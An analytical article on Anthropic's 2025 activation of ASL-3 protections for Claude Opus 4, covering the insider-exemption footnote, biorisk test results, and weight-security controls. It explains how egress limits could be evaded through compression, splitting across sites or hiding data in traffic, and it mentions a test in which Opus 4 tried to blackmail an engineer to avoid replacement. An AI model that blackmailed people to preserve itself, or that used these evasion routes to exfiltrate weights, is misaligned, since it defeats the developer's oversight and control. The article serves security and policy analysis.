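# Anthropic's 2025 activation of ASL-3 security and the exclusion of insiders with access to model weights

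## What is the ASL-3 standard, and what happened in May 2025?

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, devised for models capable enough to do catastrophic harm in the wrong hands. It protects against both misuse by users and theft of the model itself. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It wrote in its announcement that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it found that the model did not. Eight days earlier, the company had changed a footnote in its safety policy, removing some of its own staff from the people ASL-3 must guard the model against.

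### What a thief gets

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. The weights hold what the model learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Ordinary users never receive the weights; they send requests to servers that run Claude, and only the answers come back. This lets Anthropic intervene in several ways. It trains the model to refuse certain requests, runs other programs that screen the traffic, and can close accounts.

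Someone who steals the weights escapes nearly all of these safeguards. The copy runs on the thief's own machines, where nobody screens or logs anything, and Anthropic cannot repair or recall it. The copied model still has the refusals it learned in training, but a little further training (fine-tuning) can remove them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) acknowledges in a footnote "the likely ease of bypassing or removing safeguards via fine-tuning".

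Unlimited access to a model is especially valuable for the kind of harm Anthropic had in mind. Building a biological weapon, for instance, is slow, takes skill and often fails. According to experts Anthropic consulted for its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), most of the help a model could give would come through repeated exchanges over a long period. A user of the official service would have to get past the safeguards again and again without Anthropic noticing, whereas someone who had stolen the model's weights could keep asking without that obstacle.

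### Thresholds and safeguards

ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which the company first published in September 2023. It commits Anthropic not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless it has protections that keep the risk acceptable. The policy is voluntary. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article published the day Opus 4 was released, pointed out that Anthropic judges its own compliance and that a breach has no consequences except to its reputation.

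Version 2 of the policy, in force from October 2024, sets Capability Thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which protections must rise to a standard called the Required Safeguard. Deployment Standards deal with misuse of a running model, and Security Standards deal with theft of the weights. Since version 2, the ASL labels refer only to protections. In the first version they also referred to models, which is why people still say "an ASL-3 model" when they mean a model that Anthropic keeps under ASL-3 protections.

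Anthropic first does a quick check of whether a model is notably more capable than the last one it examined in full. A model qualifies if its "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, has grown fourfold, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. Anthropic then assesses qualifying models comprehensively. Testers use versions without the usual safety training, because under the policy they must assume that attackers may break the safeguards or steal the weights. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, base their decision on a report of the findings.

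They decide whether Anthropic has shown that the model is safely below the threshold. If Anthropic cannot show this, it must act as though the model had crossed the threshold, which means moving to the ASL-3 safeguards and checking that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4. According to a footnote, there may be a "substantial period" in which a model is not demonstrably near a threshold but nobody can rule the danger out. Opus 4 was in this position, based on evidence about its knowledge of biological weapons.

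Under these rules, a company that needs ASL-3 and does not have it ready may use interim measures that give the same level of assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those fail, it must withdraw the model from use or, where security is the problem, delete the weights. It must also pause the training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place. The exact content of the standard therefore matters commercially, because a shortfall could stop Anthropic's next model. Anthropic can also amend the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up.

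### CBRN-3 and AI R&D-4

Two Capability Thresholds lead to ASL-3. One is CBRN-3, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. To test for this, Anthropic compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have funding and up to a year, but no special expertise at the outset. The company acknowledges that the comparison is hard to make in practice and that it is unsure exactly where the threshold should lie. The policy's wording is also slightly inconsistent, since the main table refers to helping people create or obtain *and* deploy weapons, while the appendix has "obtaining, producing,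 or deploying".

Anthropic requires a model at CBRN-3 to meet both the ASL-3 Deployment Standard and the ASL-3 Security Standard. Its reason is that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and it is not clear that defences would improve to match. The Deployment Standard guards against amateurs using the capability through the public service, and the Security Standard guards against them getting it from a stolen copy of the model.

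A model reaches the AI R&D-4 threshold when it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. When the company introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024, it said it worried that such systems might bring rapid and unpredictable advances, faster than anyone could evaluate them. As with CBRN-3, Anthropic must meet the ASL-3 Security Standard, but the policy replaces the ASL-3 Deployment Standard with a requirement to write an "affirmative case". This document must identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals (goals that their developers did not intend) and explain how Anthropic has reduced them to an acceptable level. To rule the threshold out, the company need only show that a model cannot carry out, on its own, a wide range of software tasks that would take a human expert two to eight hours.

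Security is therefore the one ASL-3 standard that both thresholds share, and any change to it has to make sense for two quite different dangers. The standard also has to cover every model between these thresholds and the next ones up, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5. At CBRN-4, a model could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. At AI R&D-5, AI would compress about two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. The policy calls for, or expects to call for, ASL-4 security only at these higher thresholds, and that level is meant to stop theft by states.

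### From ASL-2 to ASL-3

Anthropic released every model before Opus 4 under ASL-2. The comparison below covers the security half of each standard and gives the aims in Anthropic's wording.

| | ASL-2 Security Standard | ASL-3 Security Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A system that can "likely thwart most opportunistic attackers" | "Highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" |
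| Attackers in view | People who take advantage of an easy opening | Sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state |
| First Claude model released under it | All models before Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 |

The two also differ in form. ASL-2 is mostly a list of good practices, such as supplier reviews, visitor logs, staff training and disk encryption. ASL-3 sets a result and leaves Anthropic to show that it has reached it, through threat modelling, audit planning and other steps. "Most attackers" can be read broadly or narrowly, and its meaning depends mostly on a separate list of who counts as an attacker.

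The ASL-3 Deployment Standard requires safeguards that hold up against persistent attempts at misuse. At the launch of Opus 4, the main safeguard was a set of classifiers, language models that Anthropic trained to read users' messages and Claude's replies and block harmful material as it appears. The announcement referred to CBRN information in general, but a footnote in the fuller report says that the classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards across many harmful requests, rather than to withhold single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Anthropic supplemented them with slower monitoring after the fact, payments to outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and a procedure for retraining the classifiers within days or weeks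 of a new attack. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

### Spring 2025

Anthropic had already considered ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, and concluded it was unnecessary. After that launch, it decided to have the protections ready for its next, most advanced model whether or not tests showed a need for them.

- 31 March 2025: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) takes effect. It adds CBRN-4 and splits the threshold for AI research into AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5. Employees count among the attackers that ASL-3 security must withstand, and a footnote exempts only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", that is, staff working for or under pressure from a government.
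- 14 May 2025: Version 2.2 takes effect. The new footnote also exempts insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process model weights. In its version history Anthropic calls this "a minor revision", and the policy's changelog gives the company's reasons.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 and activates ASL-3 for it. The model became available at about 9:45 in the morning, Pacific time, together with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Obsolete criticised the company the same day, but over a different matter, a promise from 2023 to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3.
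- 23 May 2025: The first public criticism of the insider change appears. It came from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who posted it on X and on two discussion forums; one copy is in Greenblatt (2024), in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, a running thread that he had opened the year before.

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the new version still commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

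Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it first released a model under it, and the timing became controversial. It led Greenblatt to suspect that the company's defences met the new standard but not the old one. He also objected that a last-minute change leaves outsiders no time to respond, and that Anthropic had explained why it thought the narrower standard was sufficient but not why it made the change at that point.

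## Why were the protections activated before Anthropic knew they were needed?

Anthropic's policy requires the stronger ASL-3 protections when the company cannot rule out that a model needs them, so it could activate them for Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model was dangerous. By May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its best model needed them because of biological weapons risks. It had also decided, after launching Claude Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next most advanced model in any case.

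### The burden of proof

Section 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires the company to show that a model is unlikely to reach a Capability Threshold even after outsiders improve it. The improvements that count are those a moderately resourced group could make without confidential information, such as better prompting or extra software tools. The test therefore has to cover what the model could do some months later, when a thief may have the weights and may have improved the model, so a model that scores just below the threshold on the day of testing can still fail.

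To make this showing, Anthropic first maps the threats by identifying who would attack, by what route, where the model's help would make the difference, and what harm would follow. It must also argue that it hasn't missed any threat that carries substantial risk. It then runs evaluations, which must give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and checks that a poor score reflects the model's abilities rather than a badly built test.

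The third part is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model. Testers remove the safety training and consider the tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. If the model then gives sufficiently useful help, the showing fails. Last, Anthropic forecasts how much the scores will rise with further training and better elicitation before the next full round of tests. These forecasts are informal, and the company acknowledges in a footnote that estimating such effects is very difficult.

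Proving that a model cannot do something is hard, and it gets harder as the model improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), which reports the tests of Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, distinguishes two kinds of test. A low score on a "rule-out" test shows that a model lacks an ability, but a high score does not show that the model has it. Showing that requires a "rule-in" test, which is usually an expensive trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, and a model that scores high on them has not been shown to be either safe or dangerous.

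To prepare the decision, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team ran the tests and wrote them up, and its Alignment Stress Testing team criticised the result. Anthropic tested several snapshots of each model (versions saved at different points in training) and compiled all the scores into a final report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision. Under the policy, they must share a decision to release with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but neither body has to approve it. Government institutes in the US and the UK also tested Opus 4 before release, though Anthropic did not include their findings in the card.

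### What the tests of Opus 4 found

CBRN-3 covers four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic's own testing covered only biological ones. For chemical weapons it used analysis by the two government institutes. For nuclear and radiological weapons it depended on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only general results and guidance.

The test closest to the wording of the threshold was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, all of which contained critical failures. The control group averaged 25% (± 13), the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11) and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Anthropic divides a group's score by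 the control group's and calls the result "uplift", which was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 had reached 1.53 in the previous round, after regrading.

Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, so the result was acceptable if the threshold is read literally. But Anthropic judged the result close enough to the threshold that it could not rule out the danger. This seems right, because with a control score of 25%, an uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, which is well within the stated margin around Opus 4's 63%.

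The upper threshold is harder to make sense of. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not say whether scores could go above 100%. If they could not, no model could have reached the level of significant risk against this control group. The groups were also small. By a crude calculation that assumes both averages were off by their full margins in opposite directions, Opus 4's true uplift could be anywhere from about 1.3 to above 6, a range that includes both of Anthropic's thresholds.

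The other biological tests gave a mixed picture:

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition trial (uplift) | Acceptable up to 2.8; significant added risk from 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out; above 0.80 rules in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 0.720 | 0.635 |
| Weapons knowledge, 33 questions | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% (27) | 17 | 17 |
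| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| General laboratory biology, four tasks | Human level on all four | Three of four | Nearing human level on three |
| DNA designs that get past suppliers' screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

The long virology tasks were the most worrying. In these tests, the model works as an agent, carrying out many steps by itself with software tools to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a dangerous virus. Over five attempts, Opus 4 scored above the rule-in level on one task and not far below it on the other. Most of its improvement over earlier models was in designing genetic sequences.

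Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte also spent three days questioning versions of the models with and without safety training. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. It still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. According to Anthropic, some outside testers found that Opus 4 behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

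The question-and-answer tests contributed little to the decision. Opus 4 did slightly worse on weapons knowledge than Sonnet 3.7, which had answered 18 of the 33 questions better than experts. Anthropic considers the human grading unreliable, however. Sonnet 3.7 had also beaten the experts on the virology questions with images, and Anthropic called that test saturated, meaning too easy to be informative. Ho and Berg thought calling it saturated was probably a mistake, since the best score by any model at the time was 43.8%. Whether or not the test was saturated, Sonnet 3.7 had passed the level that was supposed to signal danger, and Anthropic had cleared it for ASL-2.

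None of this involved laboratory work, and a good written plan does not give anyone the manual skill or equipment to grow a virus. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how much such skill matters and how far uplift in a trial carries over to the real world. Ho and Berg concluded that tests of this kind are not strong evidence that AI can enable amateurs to build biological weapons. They still considered the activation "largely justified", because the tests showed that the danger was plausible and could not rule it out. That was enough to justify activation because the rule puts the burden of proof on the company.

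### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 on the same day as Opus 4 and left it under the baseline protections. It justified this mainly by comparing Sonnet 4 with other models. Sonnet 4's uplift was much nearer to that of Sonnet 3.7 than to that of Opus 4, and the Deloitte specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. They saw some improvement, but not enough to increase harm.

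Greenblatt, the researcher who first publicly criticised the insider change, doubted that Anthropic could rule out that Sonnet 4 and other models weaker than Opus 4 had reached the threshold. He asked how sure the company could be that Sonnet 4 would not substantially help amateurs once an attacker had put realistic effort into improving it. He noted that models already outperformed expert virologists on some of the best available tests and that the risk was poorly understood. He thought the same objection applied at least as strongly to other AI companies, which disclosed less of their reasoning.

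Anthropic's figures partly support this objection. A score below 0.50 on the virology tasks rules out the danger, but Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635. Those scores fall in a middle range where Anthropic's own rules call for additional evaluation. Anthropic commented that Sonnet 4 remained below the rule-*in* level, but to keep a model at ASL-2, the company has to rule the danger out. In the report on the activation, Anthropic went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.635.

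The human trial could have served as the additional evaluation, but participants used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was "likely less capable" than the released model. Anthropic said it planned more testing and did not expect it to change the outcome. That statement came before Greenblatt wrote, but it is the closest thing to a reply. The comparison with Sonnet 3.7 is also only as reliable as the earlier decision to clear that model.

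The June 2025 post *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* criticized Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for publishing results that often look strong without explaining why they indicate safety, and for failing to draw out their models' full abilities. The first complaint applies to Sonnet 4, because Anthropic published no argument for why scores in the middle zone met its burden of proof. It also seems to have applied that burden less strictly to Sonnet 4 than to Opus 4. Sonnet 4 was probably the less dangerous model, and every comparison Anthropic made on the main biological tests either supports this or shows no difference.

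### How Anthropic ruled out ASL-4

A company that moves a model up to ASL-3 must also check that ASL-3 is enough. For weapons, this meant showing that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4, the level at which a model could substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic called its understanding of that threat preliminary, but was confident that the model was well below that level.

One bioengineering and biosecurity expert tested Opus 4 over two days and found it about as capable as a version of Sonnet 3.7 without safety training. It offered some help in at least one place, but was unlikely to help experts enough to cause serious concern. In another test, the models used specialist software to analyse and engineer pathogens. All the models scored clearly below the rule-out threshold on four of the six tasks. Some of the higher scores on the other two came from models finding answers in the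 literature or recalling them from training, which the test was not meant to measure.

Anthropic also tested the models with questions on creative ways to engineer harmless organisms. Opus 4 scored 0.45 (± 0.08) and Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41 (± 0.1). The company treated these scores as only weak evidence because the test had no passing mark and no measured human score for comparison. It also worried that it might not notice a threshold being crossed through a series of small gains.

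The card's labels for AI research are confusing. Anthropic calls the AI R&D-4 threshold "ASL-4 autonomy", although a model at that threshold needs only ASL-3 security and the written case about misaligned goals. Ruling out AI R&D-4 also rules out the higher AI R&D-5 threshold, which requires ASL-4 security.

Opus 4 had mixed results on the policy's shortcut, a set of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 difficult programming problems, short of the required half. But it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at a data-cleaning task from the evaluation organisation METR, well over the 20% threshold. Anthropic declared that task saturated and turned to harder tests of AI research.

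On a small set of research projects modelled on Anthropic's own staff's work, Opus 4 scored 0.355, against a rule-out level of 0.6. Four researchers also tried the model on their own work, and none thought it could replace a junior colleague. The older Sonnet 3.7 scored higher on the research projects, at 0.440. Anthropic suggested that this might be partly because it had tuned the prompts for Sonnet 3.7. If so, the tests understated what Opus 4 could do, which the elicitation requirement is meant to prevent. Still, Opus 4 scored well below 0.6 and the researchers were unanimous, so the conclusion was probably sound.

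### Three claims about Opus 4

Press reports ran together three different claims about why Opus 4 had the new protections:

- Opus 4 had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic never claimed this.
- Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed it. This was the company's finding from the tests.
- Anthropic had already decided to protect its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed a need.

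Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky", only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). But he contributed to the confusion in the same interview. He spoke of someone trying to synthesise "something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu", and said the company's modelling suggested that "this might be possible". Taken alone, those remarks sound like an announcement that the model was dangerous.

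In such cases, Kaplan said, Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution". He had in mind a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, getting a far more destructive weapon than he otherwise could. Kaplan observed that most methods open to terrorists might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. When the possible loss is that large, a fairly small chance that the model is dangerous can justify protecting it.

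News outlets explained the activation differently. Obsolete described Opus 4 as the first Anthropic model to "trigger" the protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* presented the activation as a proactive choice during development. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* wrongly called it a response to a test in which Opus 4, facing replacement, tried to blackmail an engineer. The blackmail test was part of a separate assessment of the model's behaviour, and Anthropic used ASL-3 because of the risk of biological weapons.

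Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before it might be obliged to use them, and it expected to need practice in running and improving them. Preparing early also had a commercial side. Kaplan told Perrigo earlier in May, while the company was finishing the safeguards, that "we really don't want to impact customers". A company that starts building its protections only after a model fails the test may have to hold that model back.

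Because of this decision, Anthropic would have activated ASL-3 even if Opus 4 had passed every test. How dangerous the model was therefore has to be judged from the test results, not from the activation.

### "Precautionary and provisional"

Anthropic described the activation as a "precautionary and provisional action", but its policy required it. Anthropic had "not yet determined" Opus 4's true ability. According to the announcement, the policy allows the company to use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, and requires the higher standard for any model it has not shown to be sufficiently far below a threshold. Once the test results left Anthropic unable to show this for Opus 4, it could not release the model without ASL-3 protections. It had them ready at launch because of its early decision.

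"Provisional" means that Anthropic could reverse the step. The company wrote that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Kaplan also told Perrigo that Opus 4 could return to ASL-2. But under the policy, a model just short of the threshold does not qualify for ASL-2. Anthropic would have had to show, with all four parts of the case, that Opus 4 was *sufficiently far* below it. That case would also have become harder to make over time, since better prompting and tools can make an existing model more useful to an attacker.

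Anthropic appears never to have settled the question publicly. It revised the system card in July and September 2025 but kept its May statement that it had "not yet determined" the model's status. The company later concluded that its thresholds were ambiguous.

Within about three months, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI joined Anthropic in saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a follow-up to the June post. A company that can no longer argue that its model is too weak to help an attacker has to rely on its safeguards against both misuse of the public service and theft of the weights.

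## What security controls did Anthropic put in place?

Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls to protect the weights of Claude Opus 4 and explained four in some detail. It limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, requires a second person to approve access to the weights, blocks unapproved software on employees' devices, and reviews changes to sensitive code more strictly. These are sensible defences against outside thieves, but Anthropic has published little evidence of how well they work.

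### Six routes to the weights

Anthropic first considered how someone might steal the model weights. It consulted outside partners to check that it had not missed a route, and ran simulated attacks to find gaps in its defences. Its May 2025 report on the activation lists six routes. Four get an attacker into the company's systems, one extends the access of somebody already inside, and one gets the data out.

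| Route | What an attacker might do | Main control against it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Infect a laptop with malware, trick someone into giving up a password, steal a phone | Allowlisting of software |
| Supply chain | Tamper with a software library or programming tool, or attack a cloud provider that Anthropic uses | Reviewed and signed code changes |
| Physical attack | Break into an office to steal a device or plant a bug, or coerce an employee | None of the four |
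| Cloud systems | Attack servers that face the internet, or exploit a badly configured service | None of the four |
| Privilege escalation | Turn limited, legitimate access into access to the weights | Two-party control |
| Exfiltration | Send the weights out over the network, from a compromised device or through an outside service | Egress bandwidth control |

Anthropic itself matched three of the controls to attack routes, but not two-party control. That control fits privilege escalation best because it makes a single compromised account less useful. The company relies on more ordinary measures against physical and cloud attacks. It secures its offices in layers, manages guests and destroys old storage media. In the cloud, it sets configuration standards, restricts where data may go and reviews infrastructure changes for security.

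An outsider usually has to get through several stages to steal the weights. Someone who tricks an engineer into revealing a password still needs approval to reach the weights, and then has to move a very large file out of the data centre before anyone notices. The weights can therefore stay protected even if each control sometimes fails, as long as one weakness does not defeat several controls at once. An employee with approved access skips most of these stages, so Anthropic would depend mainly on the bandwidth limit and monitoring to stop them.

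### Limiting how fast data can leave

The weights of a large model take up far more space than most secrets, which are small files that a thief can copy quickly. In February 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, who later criticised the insider change, argued that this might make weights much easier to protect. His post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed capping the data that can leave a data centre so that stealing a model would take too long to be practical.

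Anthropic calls its limit on outgoing traffic "egress bandwidth control". The non-binding list of planned ASL-3 security measures it published in October 2024 did not include this limit. By May 2025 the company had introduced it, describing it as more experimental than its other controls, many of which it had copied from security-conscious organisations.

A file of S bytes contains 8S bits, so sending it over a connection that carries r bits per second takes 8S/r seconds. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte (a trillion bytes). The last column shows the same model after a thief has compressed it to a sixteenth of its size.

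| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | Compressed to a sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 50 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 5.8 days |

Anthropic has not published its actual speed limit or the exact size of its models. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the weights as "multi-terabyte", a size that would at least double the times in the table.

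The upload limit helps if the transfer takes longer than Anthropic needs to notice and stop it. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief might finish before anyone read the alert, but at 1 megabit per second the security team would have about three months to respond. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats ten hours as clearly too short a theft time.

A firm cap on outbound data also gives assurance that detection cannot. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. The cap works even if the defender did not foresee the attack, but the total must stay low, which is difficult for a company that sells access to its models.

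### Customers, compression and copies

Claude's answers have to leave the data centre, so Anthropic cannot set the cap below its ordinary traffic. Suppose a service sends 100 million answers a day, each 2,000 bytes long. That is 200 gigabytes a day, or about 19 megabits per second on average. A thief who used the whole allowance could move a terabyte in five days, but customers would receive no answers and would complain. Using only a tenth of it would take 50 days and be much harder to spot.

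The method therefore depends on total normal outgoing data being roughly the same size as the weights. A commenter on a forum copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* imagined an attacker hiding 128 bytes of a 0.64-terabyte model in every user session. The theft would take about 500 months at ten million sessions a month, but only about five at a billion. As a company's traffic grows, an attacker can hide more stolen data in it, so the protection weakens unless the company's models grow as well.

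A thief could also speed up the theft by compressing the weights. Developers commonly store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that a thief could probably reduce this to about one bit, and possibly less. This is the sixteenfold reduction in the table, and it would cut 50 days to about three in the example of the thief who takes a tenth of the traffic. The finding assumes that the thief can retrain the model afterwards, which takes computing power and expertise. The thief also has to compress the weights inside Anthropic's systems, where this might attract attention.

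Defenders can respond by compressing their own traffic. According to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, ordinary language compresses extremely well and weights generally do not, so a company could compress its customers' answers and lower the cap accordingly. The paper also suggests that the most capable models send out only very short answers to questions from a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the customer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every message leaving a server match an incoming request, so that a thief could not make the server send data unprompted.

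*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that a rate limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection at every place that stores the weights. A thief with access to ten sites, each capped at 100 megabits per second, could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in a little over two hours instead of 22. Claude runs on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own service, and critics later disputed whether the company's standard was met there. A developer also cannot wait 93 days to deliver a new model to another data centre, so it needs a faster channel for approved transfers, which a thief would target.

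Anthropic called its bandwidth controls "preliminary" when it announced the activation. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low. The company could still look for unusual outgoing traffic and block it. It had to work out how data flowed out of its systems before it could restrict that flow, and it said this had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. It thought it might eventually have to move the weights to networks with no outside connection.

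Anthropic was still cautious in February 2026, when it wrote that its egress limits made large thefts "more time-consuming and detectable". *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* cites Anthropic as a company that uses egress limits for strong guarantees against theft, which is more than Anthropic had claimed.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for a much higher level of protection, describes a stricter version. It calls for hardware that physically restricts the outgoing flow of data, so that the limit holds even if nobody detects the theft. Systems that need a lot of data would sit inside the protected area, so their traffic would not count toward the limit. The standard also requires other controls wherever the weights are not substantially larger than the output that has to leave. Anthropic has said only that its restrictions operate at the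 network level.

### A second person's approval

Two-party control is meant to ensure that no single account is enough to reach the weights. An employee who needs access goes through four steps:

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that must be present at the login.
2. The employee states a reason for the request.
3. A second person approves it at the time of the request.
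4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

An attacker who steals a password still needs the key. The stated reason gives the approver a basis for judging the request. Because approval has to come at the time of the request, an attacker cannot rely on permission granted months earlier. Automatic expiry keeps down the number of accounts with live access, so the security team has fewer to watch.

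These steps closely follow Anthropic's October 2024 plan, which also aimed to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights". The company has not said how completely it achieved this, and its May 2025 policy still refers to insiders with persistent access to systems that *process* the weights. Both may be true, because an engineer can often use a server that runs a model without being able to copy the weights. The protection added by the approval rule depends on how well Anthropic prevents people who use such a system from reading the weights stored on it.

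The rule also depends on the approver, who may be busy and approve a plausible request without thinking. Two employees working together can defeat it. Anthropic has not published who may approve requests, how long permissions last or how often approvers refuse. In February 2026 the company wrote that the rule also covered other sensitive resources, but it redacted part of the description for public safety.

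The same document describes two related controls against attackers who steal a login after an employee has used it properly. Privileged cloud accounts must authenticate again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session is useful. Anthropic also rejects requests to operate on sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid. An attacker would therefore have to work from inside Anthropic's network, where its monitoring is more likely to detect them.

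### Approved software and reviewed code

Anthropic uses allowlisting on employees' devices, together with software that monitors for suspicious behaviour. Allowlisting blocks every program that the company has not approved, so it can stop new malware that ordinary antivirus software might not recognise. Anthropic claimed in May 2025 that the combination blocks "less sophisticated malware". This modest claim fits the ASL-3 standard, which is aimed mainly at attackers below the level of states.

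An allowlist does not stop an attacker from misusing an approved program. This matters at a company whose staff write and run code all day, because any approved tool that executes code can also execute harmful code. An allowlist also does not stop fake login pages, which need no software on the victim's device. Anthropic counters these with hardware keys, which work only with the genuine site. Only devices that the company manages and has explicitly approved can access systems containing model weights.

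In its February 2026 sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that most users of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approve code changes and simple commands. Human review of the remaining commands was weak even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant. Anthropic was discussing what a misaligned model might do, but an outside attacker who took over a coding agent could benefit from the same habits.

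The last of the four controls protects Anthropic's own code. An attacker who can add a few lines to the programs that handle the weights might disable another safeguard or create a hidden way in. Anthropic therefore requires extra reviews of some changes to repositories (shared stores of code) that contain weights or security infrastructure, and it names a team responsible for the most critical parts. Programmers must sign each change cryptographically, which lets the company verify whose key was used and whether anyone has altered the change since.

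Anthropic presented signing its own code changes as a defence against supply chain attacks, although this would not reveal malicious code already in an outside library. To catch such code, it scans the libraries it depends on and verifies software packages. It also uses an industry framework called SLSA to check that the finished program comes from the approved source.

In May 2025, Anthropic used Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, so that the stricter rules would not slow its programmers too much. By February 2026, the company was describing three layers of checks. People review code before it enters a shared codebase, a Claude model looks for security flaws and for changes that don't match their descriptions, and automatic tests confirm that certain rules still hold, such as that two machines that should not be able to communicate cannot. These reviews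 cover most of the important code for infrastructure and model development but only some research code.

### Staff, certificates and partners

Anthropic cited several other facts to support its claim that it met the standard. These facts show that the company put substantial effort into security, but they don't show that a capable criminal group would fail to steal the model weights.

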